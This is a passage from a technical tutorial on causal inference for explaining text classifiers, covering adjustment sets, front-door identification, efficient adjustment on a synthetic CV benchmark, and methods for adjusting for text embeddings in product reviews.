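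Adjustment becomes impossible if poor sleep also makes patients write more irritably, because poor sleep then lies on a proper causal path from cough to the prediction. Poor sleep and coffee are then both forbidden, and nothing else can block headache ← coffee ← poor sleep → message → prediction. Measuring stress wouldn't help. Van der Zander and colleagues note that a joint effect can lack an adjustment set even when the analyst has measured every variable. In that case, the analyst can still compute the effect by multiplying together the probability of each untreated variable given its direct causes, with the treatments set to the chosen values, and averaging the predictions over the resulting distribution.

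### Partly known graphs

All these checks assume a fully known graph. Algorithms that learn graphs from data often leave the direction of some arrows open, because several graphs imply the same independences. Perković and colleagues extended the adjustment criterion to such partly known graphs. A set that passes their version is valid in every possible graph, so the analyst can estimate the effect without knowing which graph is right. In the restaurant graph, {food, ambiance, noise} is valid whether the rating affects the text or the text affects the rating.

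The extended criterion forbids adjusting for any variable that might be a mediator or a descendant of one. It also adds a condition called *amenability*, which requires every path that might be causal to begin with an arrow that definitely leads out of the treatment. If the data show only that A and B are associated, A may affect B or B may affect A. No adjustment set works for both possibilities, because the effect of A on B is zero if B affects A.

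A graph may also leave out unmeasured variables. In graphs that allow for this, an arrow from service to text can mean either that service affects the text, or that it does and a hidden common cause, such as the reviewer's temperament, also influences both. Amenability then requires what Perković and colleagues call a visible arrow, one that rules out a hidden common cause.

A third variable can provide evidence for an arrow by helping to rule out a hidden common cause. Suppose the number of waiters on duty affects the service but has no other connection with the text. If temperament affected both service and text, service would be a collider on the path waiters → service ← temperament → text. The number of waiters would then be associated with the text among reviews that describe the same service. If there is no such association, the analyst can rule out the hidden common cause, provided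 that no dependencies happen to cancel. The analyst would need staffing data in addition to the reviews.

### An effect that no adjustment set can recover

Temperament is a serious problem for adjustment if it affects both the opinion of the service and the tone of the review. The analyst can't block the path service ← temperament → tone → prediction because nobody has labelled temperament or tone. Sometimes the effect of service is still identifiable, which means that the graph and the observed data determine it.

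Shpitser and colleagues show this with the *front-door graph*, which Pearl introduced. In this graph, the treatment affects the outcome only through a measured mediator, and an unmeasured variable affects the treatment and the outcome but not the mediator. No adjustment set exists, because the unmeasured variable cannot be adjusted for and the mediator is forbidden.

To apply the graph to a review, divide the text into two parts. Let M be 1 if the review contains a sentence thanking the staff and 0 if it doesn't. Suppose that service affects the prediction only through this sentence, and that temperament affects the tone of the rest but not whether the reviewer thanks anyone:

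service → thanks → prediction

service ← temperament → tone → prediction

The front-door formula is

E[f(X) | do(T = t)] = Σ_m P(M = m | T = t) Σ_t′ E[f(X) | M = m, T = t′] P(T = t′)

where t′ runs over all values of T. The formula combines two effects that the analyst can estimate separately. The effect of service on thanks needs no adjustment, because the back-door path from service reaches thanks only through the prediction, which is a collider. The effect of thanks on the prediction does need adjustment, because thanks ← service ← temperament → tone → prediction is open. Holding service fixed blocks this path.

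In an invented collection, half the reviewers are cheerful. Of these, 80% praise the service, compared with 20% of the others. Thanks appear in 75% of the reviews that praise the service and in 25% of the rest. The prediction averages

0.2 + 0.4 × thanks + 0.3 × cheerful

The true effect of service is 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.20. The raw difference between reviews that praise and criticise the service is 0.74 − 0.36 = 0.38. Adjusting for thanks gives 0.18, all of which comes from temperament, because the adjustment blocks the only causal path. This is close to the true effect only by coincidence, and it would still be 0.18 if thanks had no effect on the model's prediction.

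To apply the front-door formula, the analyst first finds that service raises the probability of thanks by 0.5, then finds that among reviews with the same opinion of the service, predictions are 0.4 higher for those with thanks. The analyst multiplies the two to get an estimate of 0.20, using no information about temperament or tone.

The front-door formula does not require measuring temperament, but its assumptions are hard to defend for real reviews. A cheerful customer is probably more likely to thank the staff after the same service, which would add an arrow from temperament to thanks. A customer who liked the waiter may also write more warmly about everything else, which would create a causal path that does not pass through the sentence of thanks. Either would make the formula invalid.

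Given the graph, algorithms can find a formula for any identifiable effect. Shpitser and colleagues observe that most applied researchers still use adjustment, because drawing a full graph is much harder than judging which variables precede the treatment and confound it. Another reason to use adjustment, according to Van der Zander and colleagues, is that its statistical properties are well understood and it has established methods for computing confidence intervals.

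## Job applications: choosing among several valid adjustment sets

Many causal graphs allow more than one valid adjustment set. All valid sets give the same answer with unlimited texts, but with only 500 texts, some sets give much more precise estimates than others. Some sets also require an analyst to know more of the graph to find them.

The CVs that Toker and colleagues generated are a convenient example because their causal graph is known exactly. Each CV is a personal statement by an invented applicant. A program drew the applicant's gender, race and age group at random and computed the other concepts from equations with random noise. The language model GPT-4o then wrote the statement.

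| Concept | Number of values | Direct causes |
|---|---|---|
| Gender | 2 | none |
| Race | 4 | none |
| Age group | 3 | none |
| Education | 4 | gender, race, age |
| Socioeconomic status | 3 | education, age |
| Work experience | 3 | education, age |
| Volunteering | 2 | education, socioeconomic status |
| Certificates | 2 | education, work experience |
| Quality (the label) | 3 | education, work experience, volunteering, certificates |

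Every concept except the label affects the text. Two other variables, a persona and a template, affect only the text. The persona consists of invented facts about the applicant's motives, skills and family, and the template is an outline based on a real personal statement. The model being explained predicts the label from the text.

### Valid sets for gender, education and work experience

Nothing in the graph affects gender, so there is no back-door path to block. The empty set is valid, and so is any combination of race, age, persona and template. A valid set must exclude education, socioeconomic status, work experience, volunteering and certificates because they are mediators, and the label because the mediators affect it.

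In the benchmark's equations, being male raises education by 0.4 of a level before rounding. Holding education fixed would remove whatever this difference contributes to the prediction. It would also open the path gender → education ← race → text → prediction and a similar path through age.

Every valid adjustment set for the effect of education contains gender, race and age. Each affects both education and the text, and only adjusting for gender can block the path education ← gender → text → prediction. The analyst may add the persona and the template but must leave out the other four concepts and the label.

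To measure the effect of education on the *label*, an analyst would need to adjust only for age, because gender and race affect the label only through education. Using the same set for the prediction would be a mistake, because the CV reveals the applicant's gender and a model may respond to it even though the label doesn't depend directly on gender.

Work experience has the largest number of valid adjustment sets. Holding age and education fixed blocks all its back-door paths. The analyst may add any combination of gender, race, socioeconomic status, volunteering, persona and template, which makes 64 valid sets, but must leave out certificates and the label.

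### What makes an estimate precise

Henckel, Perković and Maathuis (2019), in *Graphical criteria for efficient total effect estimation via adjustment*, compare valid sets in linear models, where each variable is a weighted sum of its direct causes plus noise. If an analyst estimates the effect by regression on n texts and n is large, the variance of the estimate is approximately

(1/n) × Var(f(X) | T, Z) / Var(T | Z)

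The numerator is the variation in the prediction left after accounting for the treatment concept and the adjustment set. The denominator is the variation in the treatment concept left after accounting for the adjustment set alone. A good adjustment set therefore explains much of the variation in the prediction but little of the variation in the treatment concept.

Adjusting for writing style can reduce the numerator without affecting the denominator. Suppose 500 invented CVs, 250 by men and 250 by women, are scored by a model whose prediction rises by 0.05 when the applicant is male. Half of all templates are warm in tone, and a warm template raises the prediction by 0.3. Gender and template are independent, so the analyst doesn't need to adjust for the template to avoid bias. But in a given sample, 130 of the men's CVs and 120 of the women's might have warm templates, which would increase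 the raw difference by 0.3 × 0.04 = 0.012, from 0.05 to 0.062. An imbalance at least this large, in either direction, occurs in more than a third of such samples.

Comparing CVs with the same kind of template removes this error. If the predictions have a standard deviation of 0.15 among CVs of the same gender and kind of template, adjustment reduces the standard error of the estimate from 0.019 to 0.013. Without adjustment, the analyst would need about twice as many CVs for the same precision.

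Cinelli and colleagues call such a variable a neutral control because adjusting for it neither creates nor removes bias, and they note that it may improve precision. *Neutral Controls* demonstrates this with 10,000 simulated cases in which the outcome is the sum of the treatment, twice another cause, and noise. The estimated effect is 1.00 without adjustment for the other cause and 1.01 with it, but adjustment reduces the standard error from 0.02 to 0.01.

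This works for the template because the program chose it independently of the applicant's concepts. The length of the finished text would be a riskier choice because the length may depend on the applicant's gender.

A variable that affects only the treatment is also a neutral control, but adjusting for it usually makes the estimate less precise. Gender and race are such variables when estimating the effect of education on the label. In the benchmark's equation for education, the noise has a variance of 0.5, and gender and race contribute another 0.24. Ignoring rounding and the limits of the scale, the variance of education at a given age is 0.74, and it falls to 0.5 when gender and race are also held fixed. The numerator of the formula stays the same, because gender and race don't help predict the label once education and age are known. Adjusting for them therefore raises the variance of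 the estimate by about 50%.

Henckel and colleagues drew six random linear models with the same graph to see how large such differences can be. The treatment had two direct causes, one of which also affected the outcome. A third variable affected only the outcome. Adjusting for the two causes of the treatment gave a variance between 1.5 and 5.7 times as large as adjusting for the two causes of the outcome.

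The graph also contained a variable that the treatment affected but that had no influence on the outcome, like the tip in the restaurant example. Adding it to a valid set caused no bias, but in one of the six models it raised the variance from 0.54 to 12.34. An analyst would then need about 23 times as many cases for the same precision.

### Four rules for choosing a set

The simplest rule is to adjust for all direct causes of the treatment. This set is always valid, and the analyst doesn't have to know what else affects the text. However, the estimate tends to be imprecise because these causes usually explain a lot of the treatment's variation.

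An analyst can instead adjust for every measured ancestor of the treatment or the outcome that doesn't lie on a causal path between them. An ancestor of a variable is anything that affects it, directly or through other variables. Shpitser and colleagues prove in their Theorem 6 that this set is valid if any valid set exists.

The proof is about the paths that adjustment has to block. If a path passes through a variable that isn't an ancestor of the treatment or the outcome, it must contain a collider that isn't an ancestor either, and this collider blocks it. If all the variables on a path are ancestors, any measured non-collider on it belongs to the set and blocks it. A path could therefore stay open only if every measured variable on it is both a collider and an ancestor of the treatment or the outcome. No set can block such a path, so if a valid set exists, the graph has no path like this.

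An analyst who follows Theorem 6 must know which variables affect the treatment or the outcome, but not how they affect one another. If the treatment is work experience, the analyst would only need to know that age and education affect it and that gender, race, socioeconomic status and volunteering affect the text. The arrow from socioeconomic status to volunteering could be missing or reversed without changing the adjustment set.

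Henckel and colleagues give a rule for finding the valid adjustment set whose estimate has the lowest variance. We first list the variables on the causal paths from the treatment to the outcome, leaving out the treatment. We then collect their direct causes and remove the treatment and any variables that the adjustment criterion forbids. For work experience, the variables on the causal paths are certificates, the text and the prediction. The direct causes that remain are the six other concepts, the persona and the template.

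In a linear model, no valid set gives a lower variance in large samples, however strong the effects are. *Efficient adjustment sets for population average treatment effect estimation* (2019) extends this result to estimators that don't assume linearity. It also shows how to find the best of the minimal sets, which become invalid if anything is removed. This is useful if labelling each concept is expensive.

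The table compares these rules with one by VanderWeele and Shpitser for incomplete graphs.

| Rule | What the analyst must know | Set for work experience and the prediction | Set for education and the label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct causes of the treatment | every direct cause of the treatment | age, education | gender, race, age |
| All ancestors off the causal paths | what affects the treatment or the outcome, and what lies between them | age, education, gender, race, socioeconomic status, volunteering, persona, template | gender, race, age |
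| VanderWeele and Shpitser's rule | which variables precede the treatment and affect it or the outcome | the same eight variables | gender, race, age |
| Lowest variance | the variables on the causal paths, their direct causes and their effects | the same eight variables | age |

The last three rules give the same adjustment set for work experience because every concept affects the text directly. For education and the label, only the lowest-variance rule leaves out gender and race, because including them would make the estimate less precise.

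The lowest-variance set can include unmeasured variables, such as the persona behind a real CV. The graph may then not show which of the remaining sets has the lowest variance. In an example from Henckel and colleagues, when one key variable is unavailable, adjusting for two others gives a variance of 0.75 and adjusting for nothing gives 0.97. With different effect strengths in the same graph, the variances are 0.56 and 0.50, so adjusting for nothing is better.

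### When the analyst knows only part of the graph

Under VanderWeele and Shpitser's disjunctive cause criterion, an analyst adjusts for every variable that precedes the treatment and affects the treatment, the outcome or both. VanderWeele (2019), in *Principles of confounder selection*, compares it with two common alternatives.

One alternative is to adjust for everything that precedes the treatment, which can create bias. Suppose the analyst also knows which applicants won a prize at school, which the CVs don't mention. Encouragement from their families made some applicants more likely to win a prize and later to get a degree. A talent for writing also made a prize more likely, and it improves the CV:

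education ← encouragement → prize ← talent → text → prediction

Although the applicants won their prizes years before they got their degrees, holding the prize fixed opens the path because the prize is a collider. Epidemiologists call the resulting bias *M-bias* because the graph is shaped like an M. Suppose half the applicants have encouragement and half have talent, independently. Encouragement raises the probability of a degree from 0.2 to 0.8, and talent raises the prediction by 0.3. If the probability of a prize is 0.9 for applicants with both, 0.5 for those with one and 0.1 for those with neither, adjusting for the prize lowers the estimated effect of a degree by 0.03.

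The other alternative is to adjust only for variables that affect both the treatment and the outcome, but this can leave out a variable the analyst needs. In the restaurant graph, food affects the prediction but not the service, so the analyst would leave food out. The confounding would then remain, because the common cause U is unmeasured.

The disjunctive cause criterion avoids both mistakes by excluding the prize, which affects neither education nor the text, and including the food, which affects the text. VanderWeele notes that the criterion yields a valid adjustment set whenever some subset of the measured variables is one. For a single treatment, it selects essentially the same variables as Theorem 6.

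VanderWeele adds two qualifications. The first is to leave out any variable known to be an *instrument*, which affects the treatment and has no connection with the outcome except through the treatment. Adjusting for an instrument reduces precision and can amplify bias from an unmeasured confounder. Gender and race are instruments for the effect of education on the label, so only age remains in the adjustment set. Suppose that part of the noise in education is unrecorded ambition, which also affects the label. In a linear model, the resulting bias is inversely proportional to Var(T | Z), so adjusting for gender and race as well as age multiplies the bias by 0.74 / 0.5, or about 1.5.

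*Methodological Tutorial Series for Epidemiological Studies* gives the same warning. But VanderWeele thinks analysts will rarely know enough to be sure that a variable is an instrument. In the CVs, gender is an instrument when the outcome is the label, but because the text mentions gender, it is a confounder when the outcome is the model's prediction.

The second qualification is to include a substitute for an unmeasured common cause of the treatment and the outcome, which usually reduces bias. VanderWeele advises against substitutes for variables that affect only the treatment or only the outcome. A variable that reflected one cause of only the treatment and one cause of only the outcome would be a collider, like the school prize.

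### Too many cells for 500 texts

Toker and colleagues set aside 500 texts from each of their datasets for the explanation methods. If an analyst estimates the effect of work experience by stratifying on only age and education, there are 12 strata, which the three levels of work experience divide into 36 cells averaging about 14 texts each. Adding gender, race, socioeconomic status and volunteering makes 576 strata and 1,728 cells, so most cells must be empty. The lowest-variance guarantee applies to large samples, and 500 texts are far too few for this many cells.

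The persona and the template are even less suitable for stratification. The CV dataset draws on 990 personas and 1,235 templates, so two texts in a sample of 500 will rarely share both. An analyst could group the templates into a few kinds, as in the example with warm templates.

The problem is worse in the benchmark's medical dataset, in which a disease affects seven symptoms that patients describe in forum posts. The disease and the symptoms each have three possible values. To measure the effect of dizziness, an analyst could hold the disease and the other six symptoms fixed. These seven variables make 3⁷ = 2,187 strata, which is more than four strata per text.

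Most of these strata are unnecessary. The disease is the only direct cause of dizziness and affects the posts only through the symptoms, so holding the disease fixed is enough. That leaves three strata and nine cells, with an average of 56 texts per cell. Holding the six symptoms fixed without the disease is also valid and would be more precise in a very large collection, but it requires 729 strata. Adding the disease to the six symptoms triples the number of strata and explains nothing more about the text.

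Even with only nine cells, some can be nearly empty. By the benchmark's equations, fewer than one in fifty patients with sinusitis have strong dizziness, which means about three texts at most. A similar problem affects estimates of the effect of education, because Black women aged 24 to 32 make up one in 32 applicants, or about 16 of the 500, and only about one in a thousand of them has a doctorate. The analyst can't avoid this by choosing a smaller adjustment set, because gender, race and age are all necessary.

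An additive regression on dizziness and the other six symptoms would need only 15 coefficients, but it assumes that the explained model doesn't respond to combinations of symptoms.

Approx matches texts on their concept labels. To handle empty cells, Toker and colleagues' version accepts one mismatch when no candidate agrees on all the other concepts, and that mismatch might be on a confounder such as age. Another problem is that the method also matches on mediators. For gender, it compares applicants with the same education and work experience, whereas the benchmark's reference effects are total effects. Its estimates were still closer to the reference effects, on average, than those obtained by having a language model rewrite the texts.

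### When plausible sets disagree

An analyst may not be able to tell whether a variable is a confounder or a mediator. In the benchmark, education affects socioeconomic status, but for real applicants, family income might also affect education. When estimating the effect of education, the analyst should hold status fixed if the CVs mainly report the status applicants grew up with, but not if they mainly report the status that applicants' education led to.

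Reporting the estimates from both sets is honest but may leave a wide range of answers. Ghosh and Rothenhäusler (2026), in *Which Covariates to Adjust for?*, show that adjusting for all the candidate variables, or only for those that the candidate sets share, can fail badly. In one simulation, X₁ and X₂ were both confounders, and 95% confidence intervals from adjusting only for X₁ never contained the true effect. In another, X₂ was a collider like the school prize, and intervals from adjusting for both variables never contained the true effect.

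The method searches for population weights that make all the candidate sets give the same average effect, and chooses the weights that change the population least. The weights may depend only on variables that every candidate set contains. If at least one set is valid, this shared effect is the true effect in the reweighted population, and the analyst doesn't need to know which set is valid.

Suppose half the applicants are young. Without adjustment for socioeconomic status, the estimated effect of a degree is 0.10 for young applicants and 0.30 for older ones, an average of 0.20. With adjustment, the estimates are 0.14 and 0.22, an average of 0.18. If two-thirds of the applicants were young, both pairs of estimates would average 0.167.

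In both simulated cases, about 95% of the new intervals contained the effect in the reweighted population. They were less than half as wide as intervals covering the full range of the candidates' confidence intervals. But the method estimates the effect in the reweighted population, which may not be the population an auditor cares about. It also fails if one set gives a higher estimate than the other in every group, because no weights can then make the averages equal. And if none of the candidate sets is valid, agreement between their estimates is not evidence that the estimates are correct.

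### Learning a graph from the explained model

An analyst might try to learn a graph from the model instead of drawing one from knowledge of applicants. Nussbaum-Hoffer, Calderon and colleagues (2026) developed a method for this in *LLM Explainability with Counterfactual Chains and Causal Graphs* and applied it to three language models.

Each model first classifies a collection of texts and proposes concepts that distinguish the classes. It then records which classes each concept supports in each text. A headache, for example, might count as evidence for both migraine and sinusitis. The model then rewrites the texts repeatedly, trying to change one concept at a time. The method keeps a rewrite if the intended concept changed as planned and at most one or two others changed. Finally, an algorithm infers a graph from the concept values and predictions.

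The resulting graph describes the model. It runs from text to concepts to prediction, because its concepts are the model's interpretations of an existing text. The graphs used for adjustment run from concepts to text to prediction. For the benchmark's medical posts, the three models proposed similar concepts, which matched the symptoms in the benchmark's equations. But the arrows between the concepts differed from model to model, even though the same process produced the posts for all three.

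An analyst can't use such a graph to decide which concepts to hold fixed in collected texts. Dizziness and light sensitivity occur together in the posts because migraine causes both, whether or not a model reads them. The rewriting step also changes how often concepts occur together, so the expanded collection is a poor guide to confounding in the original one.

Checking whether the learned graph describes the model correctly is also hard. Nussbaum-Hoffer and colleagues had no true graph to compare it with, so they tested whether a variable's direct causes in the graph predicted it better than other sets of concepts did. For Gemini 2 Flash on the medical posts, the direct causes of the prediction gave an accuracy of 0.67, against an average of 0.61 for sets that left out at least one of them. This is evidence that the graph contains useful information, but good predictors need not be causes.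 The same model also proposed the concepts, labelled them and judged the rewrites, so its errors could affect every step.

Adjustment requires a graph of the process that produced the texts, and the benchmark's equations provide one for the generated CVs. Toker and colleagues don't claim that these equations describe real applicants, and they don't need to, because they are testing explanation methods on a model's responses to the generated texts. An analyst with real CVs would have to reconsider each arrow missing from the graph. For example, if gender affects work experience through career breaks, {age, education} remains valid for the effect of work experience only if the text doesn't reveal gender. Otherwise the analyst must add gender, which was optional in the benchmark's graph.

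## Product reviews: adjusting for the text that carries the concept

Most collections of product reviews have no labels for the kind of product, the reviewer's tone or the quality of the writing, and any of these may be a confounder. Suppose a model reads reviews of recorded music and predicts sales, and an analyst wants to know how much a favourable opinion raises the prediction. Reviewers may like vinyl records more often than CDs, and the model may predict different sales for the two. The format is unlabelled, but the reviews usually reveal it, so the analyst could try to adjust for the whole text or for an *embedding* of it, which is a list of several hundred numbers that a language model computes so that similar texts get similar numbers.

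### What happens when the text is held fixed

Adjusting for the whole text fails for two reasons. First, the text is a mediator, and reviews with the same text get the same prediction, so holding the text fixed leaves no difference in predictions to measure. Second, each text expresses only one opinion, so overlap fails for every text, however large the collection.

Regression can hide the problem with adjusting for text that carries the opinion. If an embedding contains everything the model uses, a flexible regression on the opinion and the embedding can reproduce f from the embedding alone and estimate the opinion's effect as zero. With a cruder embedding, the estimate depends on which signs of the opinion the embedding leaves out.

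Neubrander, Tierney and Volfovsky (2026), in *The Confounder Trap*, show how quickly overlap disappears. A text's propensity score is the probability that it has the concept, given its embedding. If the best possible classifier predicts T from the embedding with error rate e, at most a share e/α of the texts have propensity scores between α and 1 − α, because even that classifier has at least an α chance of misclassifying each text in this range. For example, if a classifier can recognise favourable reviews with a 1% error rate, at most 10% of the reviews have propensity scores between 0.1 and 0.9.

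Feldman, Venugopal and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Effect Estimation with Latent Textual Treatments*, describe the resulting trade-off. Adjusting for a richer embedding leaves less variation in the treatment, while a poorer one omits confounders. *Text Rationalization for Robust Causal Effect Estimation* (2025) reports a simulation in which redundant words made the estimated propensity scores extreme, even though the true confounder left enough overlap.

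Gat and colleagues tested matching on a propensity score computed from the text of restaurant reviews. A classifier estimated the probability that each review had the target value of the concept. The method then matched each review to the one with the closest score among those that had the target value. Measured against the effects of human edits, the average error was 0.70 for this method and 0.66 for choosing a review with the target value at random. With ten matches per review, the errors fell to 0.57 for propensity matching and 0.54 for random choice.

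One interpretation is that the method selects atypical reviews. A complaint about the service might score 0.02 for the probability that it praises the service, while most reviews that praise it score about 0.98. The closest match is then a review that scores perhaps 0.55, with faint praise or a wrong label. A review chosen at random from those labeled as praise would usually praise the service clearly. The score also contains little information about the food, the ambiance or the noise, so matching on it does little to control for them.

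### Papers with theorems and comments with gender labels

Adjusting for text can work if the treatment is outside the text being adjusted for. Veitch, Sridhar and Blei (2019), in *Adapting Text Embeddings for Causal Inference*, ask whether including a theorem makes a computer science paper more likely to be accepted at a conference. Papers on technical subjects tend to need theorems and may also have different acceptance rates. The treatment is whether the word "Theorem" appears in the paper, and they adjust for the text of the abstract. Two papers with similar abstracts can differ in whether they contain a theorem, so overlap is possible.

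The other example is a gender label next to the username on a Reddit comment. The writer's gender may affect what the comment says, so the text is a mediator, and holding it fixed gives the direct effect of the label. Overlap is possible because men and women can write similar comments.

Even then, a whole abstract has too much detail for precise estimates from a few thousand papers. Veitch and colleagues reduce it to an embedding that keeps only the information needed for adjustment. A confounder must affect both treatment and outcome, so information that helps predict only one of them can be discarded. They prove that if adjusting for the full text is valid, adjusting for such an embedding is valid too.

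The embedding comes from training the language model BERT to predict the treatment, the outcome with and without the treatment, and words hidden from the text, all at the same time. Predicting hidden words helps the model keep information that matters for understanding language, on the assumption that people judge papers and comments by what they understand.

Veitch and colleagues tested this on 11,778 real papers with simulated acceptance decisions. In one comparison, the true effect was 0.06 and the unadjusted difference was 0.14. Their embedding gave estimates of 0.07 or 0.09, depending on the estimator, while BERT's ordinary embedding gave −0.25 or −0.28. With the real decisions, the acceptance rate was 0.21 higher for papers with a theorem than for others, and adjustment reduced this difference to between 0.16 and 0.18.

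An analyst could use the same approach to explain a model that reads whole papers. The abstract doesn't determine the model's prediction, so papers with similar abstracts can still get different predictions. But if authors mention their theorems in the abstract, the abstract is partly an effect of the treatment and reveals it. For a model that reads a comment together with a gender label, the analyst can get the direct effect without adjustment by changing the label and running the model again.

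Veitch and colleagues state that their method requires both treatment and outcome to be external to the text. A reviewer's opinion of a product doesn't meet this condition.

### Dividing a review into parts

Gui and Veitch (2022), in *Causal Estimation for Text Data with (Apparent) Overlap Violations*, study treatments that the text itself expresses. The outcome, R, is a response to the text, such as a sale or a reply to an email. For a product review, let T be the writer's opinion (1 if favourable) and W be everything else that shapes the review, such as the kind of product. T and W may be correlated.

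Gui and Veitch's graph divides the text into three parts. X_T depends only on the opinion, X_W only on the other factors, and X_TW on both. In a record review, "I loved it" might belong to X_T, the number of discs to X_W, and praise for the warm sound of vinyl to X_TW. Gui and Veitch assume that readers always infer the opinion correctly from the text. X_T affects the response only through the opinion readers infer from it, while the other two parts can affect the response in any way.

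The effect they define is a version of the controlled direct effect:

E[ E[R | X_TW, X_W, do(T = 1)] − E[R | X_TW, X_W, do(T = 0)] | T = 1 ]

This is the average change in the response to favourable reviews when the opinion changes but X_TW and X_W stay the same. It excludes any effect of the opinion through X_TW.

X_TW and X_W block the back-door paths, so the analyst can adjust for them and leave out X_T. Overlap then requires only that reviews with the same X_TW and X_W include both favourable and unfavourable ones. Overlap appears to fail only because of X_T, which isn't needed for adjustment.

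Nobody knows which words belong to which part, but the analyst doesn't have to separate them. Let Q(t, X) be the expected response to a text X when the opinion is t. In this graph, X_T adds no information about the response once the opinion is known. Q(0, X) and Q(1, X) therefore depend only on X_TW and X_W, and carry no more information about the opinion than those parts do. They also contain everything in those parts that matters for the expected response, so adjusting for these two numbers is enough.

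In one of Gui and Veitch's simulations, a favourable review raises the response by 1, and the response is 10 higher for other formats than for CDs. If the expected responses for unfavourable and favourable CD reviews are 0 and 1, those for another format are 10 and 11. This pair of values shows whether the product is a CD, but not whether the review is favourable. Since 60% of CD reviews and 80% of the others are favourable, there is plenty of overlap between favourable and unfavourable reviews.

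### The two-stage estimator

In the first stage, Gui and Veitch train a small language model, DistilBERT, to estimate the pair. One output, or *head*, estimates the response to favourable reviews and is trained only on those reviews. Another does the same for unfavourable reviews. A third head predicts the opinion, which makes the network less likely to discard confounders, but the estimator doesn't use its output. Gui and Veitch use the network to estimate the pair for reviews that weren't in its training data.

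In the second stage, they estimate a propensity score g from the two numbers alone. The estimated effect is

(1/n₁) [ Σ_{T=1} (R − Q̂₀) − Σ_{T=0} (g / (1 − g)) (R − Q̂₀) ]

where Q̂₀ is the estimated response to an unfavourable review and n₁ is the number of favourable reviews. The first sum compares the actual responses to favourable reviews with the network's estimates of what they would have been otherwise. The second sum measures the network's errors on unfavourable reviews, weighted so that these reviews resemble the favourable ones, and subtracts them. The large-sample theory therefore tolerates a first stage that learns fairly slowly.

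Gui and Veitch tested the estimator on 10,685 Amazon reviews of music products, counting five stars as favourable and one or two as unfavourable. They simulated the responses in eight settings, with a true effect of 1 or 0 and different amounts of confounding and noise.

| Method | Average absolute bias | How often 95% intervals contained the true effect |
|---|---|---|
| No adjustment | 1.07 to 2.15 | not reported |
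| First stage only | 0.08 to 0.56 | 0% to 2% |
| Both stages | 0.002 to 0.11 | 57% to 87% |

The second stage helped a great deal, although in one setting the first stage alone had less bias (0.08 against 0.11). The intervals were still too narrow. Gui and Veitch attribute this to errors in the first stage, because coverage approached 95% in the simulations where the network was most accurate. The method for estimating the propensity score also mattered. Nearest neighbours should work in large samples according to their theory, but the intervals it produced contained the true effect at most 39% of the time.

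They also applied the estimator to complaints sent to the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau. Polite complaints were 3.8 percentage points less likely than others to get a response within 15 days. The adjusted estimate was that politeness raised the probability by 20 points, with an interval from 17 to 23. The true effect is unknown, so this estimate can't be checked against it.

Neubrander and colleagues later tested the estimator on about 13,500 Amazon reviews of health and personal care products, again with simulated outcomes. Only 2% to 6% of the texts had propensity scores between 0.1 and 0.9. With a yes-or-no outcome and weak confounding, the two-stage estimator had a bias of 0.17 even after they capped extreme scores, compared with 0.15 for no adjustment. With a continuous outcome and weak confounding, it reduced the bias from 0.61 to 0.14.

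Neubrander and colleagues attribute the lack of overlap to the network encoding the opinion. In theory the pair of expected responses can't reveal the opinion, but the network only estimates the pair. The head for unfavourable reviews is trained only on unfavourable reviews, so nothing determines how "I loved it" affects its output. If the phrase changes the output at all, the output can reveal the opinion.

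*Causal Inference with Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2024) also warns against adjusting directly for a language model's internal representation. Its method learns a smaller summary that predicts the outcome, then estimates the propensity score from that summary. Unlike Gui and Veitch's network, the model that learns the summary isn't also trained to predict the treatment.

### When the response is a model's prediction

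Gui and Veitch assume that readers use the words in X_T only to learn whether the opinion is favourable. Replacing the human response R with the prediction f(X) undermines this key assumption, because a model takes the words themselves as input and may predict lower sales for "awful" than for "mediocre", although both are unfavourable. X_T then affects the prediction even when the opinion is fixed, so the expected predictions no longer depend only on X_TW and X_W.

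This also changes what the network learns. With human responses that fit the graph, X_T doesn't help the head for unfavourable reviews make its predictions. But to predict f(X) accurately, that head has to learn how much worse "awful" is than "mediocre", and it may then give a high value to "superb" in a favourable review. In the extreme case, both heads learn to reproduce f.

In the earlier example with food and service, the true effect of service was 0.20. If both heads reproduced f exactly, the estimated effect would be zero. The second stage couldn't correct this, because it relies on the network's errors and there would be none.

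The theory behind the confidence intervals also fails, because a fixed model always returns the same prediction for the same text. The theory requires responses to vary around their expected value for a given text and opinion, as they do when different people read the same review.

The definition of the effect still makes sense for a model, and so does adjusting only for the parts of the text that don't express the concept. If an analyst could measure X_TW and X_W directly, predictions would still vary with X_T among reviews with the same values of both. But predicting the outcome no longer separates X_TW and X_W from X_T.

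### Masking the words that express the concept

Neubrander and colleagues separate the parts by hand. They define the treatment by a list of words, such as positive and negative sentiment words, and remove these words before computing the embedding, so "I loved this book" and "I hated this book" get the same embedding. If the remaining text carries no information about the treatment beyond what the confounders carry, the embedding has at least as much overlap as the confounders themselves.

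They first tested this on simulated documents with a true effect of 0.5. Without adjustment, the bias was 0.11. When they summarised the full documents by their topics, nearly all the propensity scores fell below 0.1 or above 0.9. After they removed the treatment words, only 1.7% did, and the bias was about 0.01.

While training DistilBERT on the Amazon reviews, they replaced the sentiment words with blanks and penalised extreme propensity scores. They then applied the trained network to the original, unblanked reviews, because the pattern of blanks can reveal the treatment. Between 87% and 98% of the texts had scores in the desired range, and the bias fell to 0.03 with a yes-or-no outcome and weak confounding.

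An analyst could also use masking when the outcome is a model's prediction, by running f on the full review but adjusting only for the masked version. This gives a direct effect, since it holds the rest of the review fixed. If satisfied customers also write longer reviews, adjustment removes the effect of the extra length. The length also makes the opinion easier to predict from the masked text.

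The method depends on a list of sentiment words, but many opinions, such as "Our waiter forgot us twice", contain no obvious sentiment word. When such a list exists, the analyst can often replace "loved" with "hated" and run the model again. This measures a similar direct effect without adjustment, though some of the edited sentences may be unnatural.

### Removing the concept from the embedding

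Another approach is to compute the embedding from the full text and then remove the concept from it. Feldman and colleagues subtract the value that the treatment predicts from each number in the embedding. They prove that the bias is at most 2Lδ, where δ measures how much the other features of treated and untreated texts still differ after adjustment, and L measures how sensitive the expected outcome is to such differences.

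In their simulations, this reduced the bias compared with adjusting for the full embedding. But they generated the outcomes from the reduced embeddings, which favours the method. They also had language models write responses with more or less of the feature to the same base texts, so the two groups started from the same material, unlike groups of collected reviews.

The food and service example shows what can go wrong with collected reviews. Suppose one number in the embedding is 1 if a review praises the food and 0 otherwise, and averages 0.8 among reviews that praise the service and 0.2 among the others. After subtracting these averages, a linear regression on service and the new number gives an effect of 0.50, the same as with no adjustment, because the subtraction has removed the number's association with service, which caused the confounding. You can still tell from the new number whether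 a review praises the service, since it is 0.2 or −0.8 if the review does and 0.8 or −0.2 if it doesn't.

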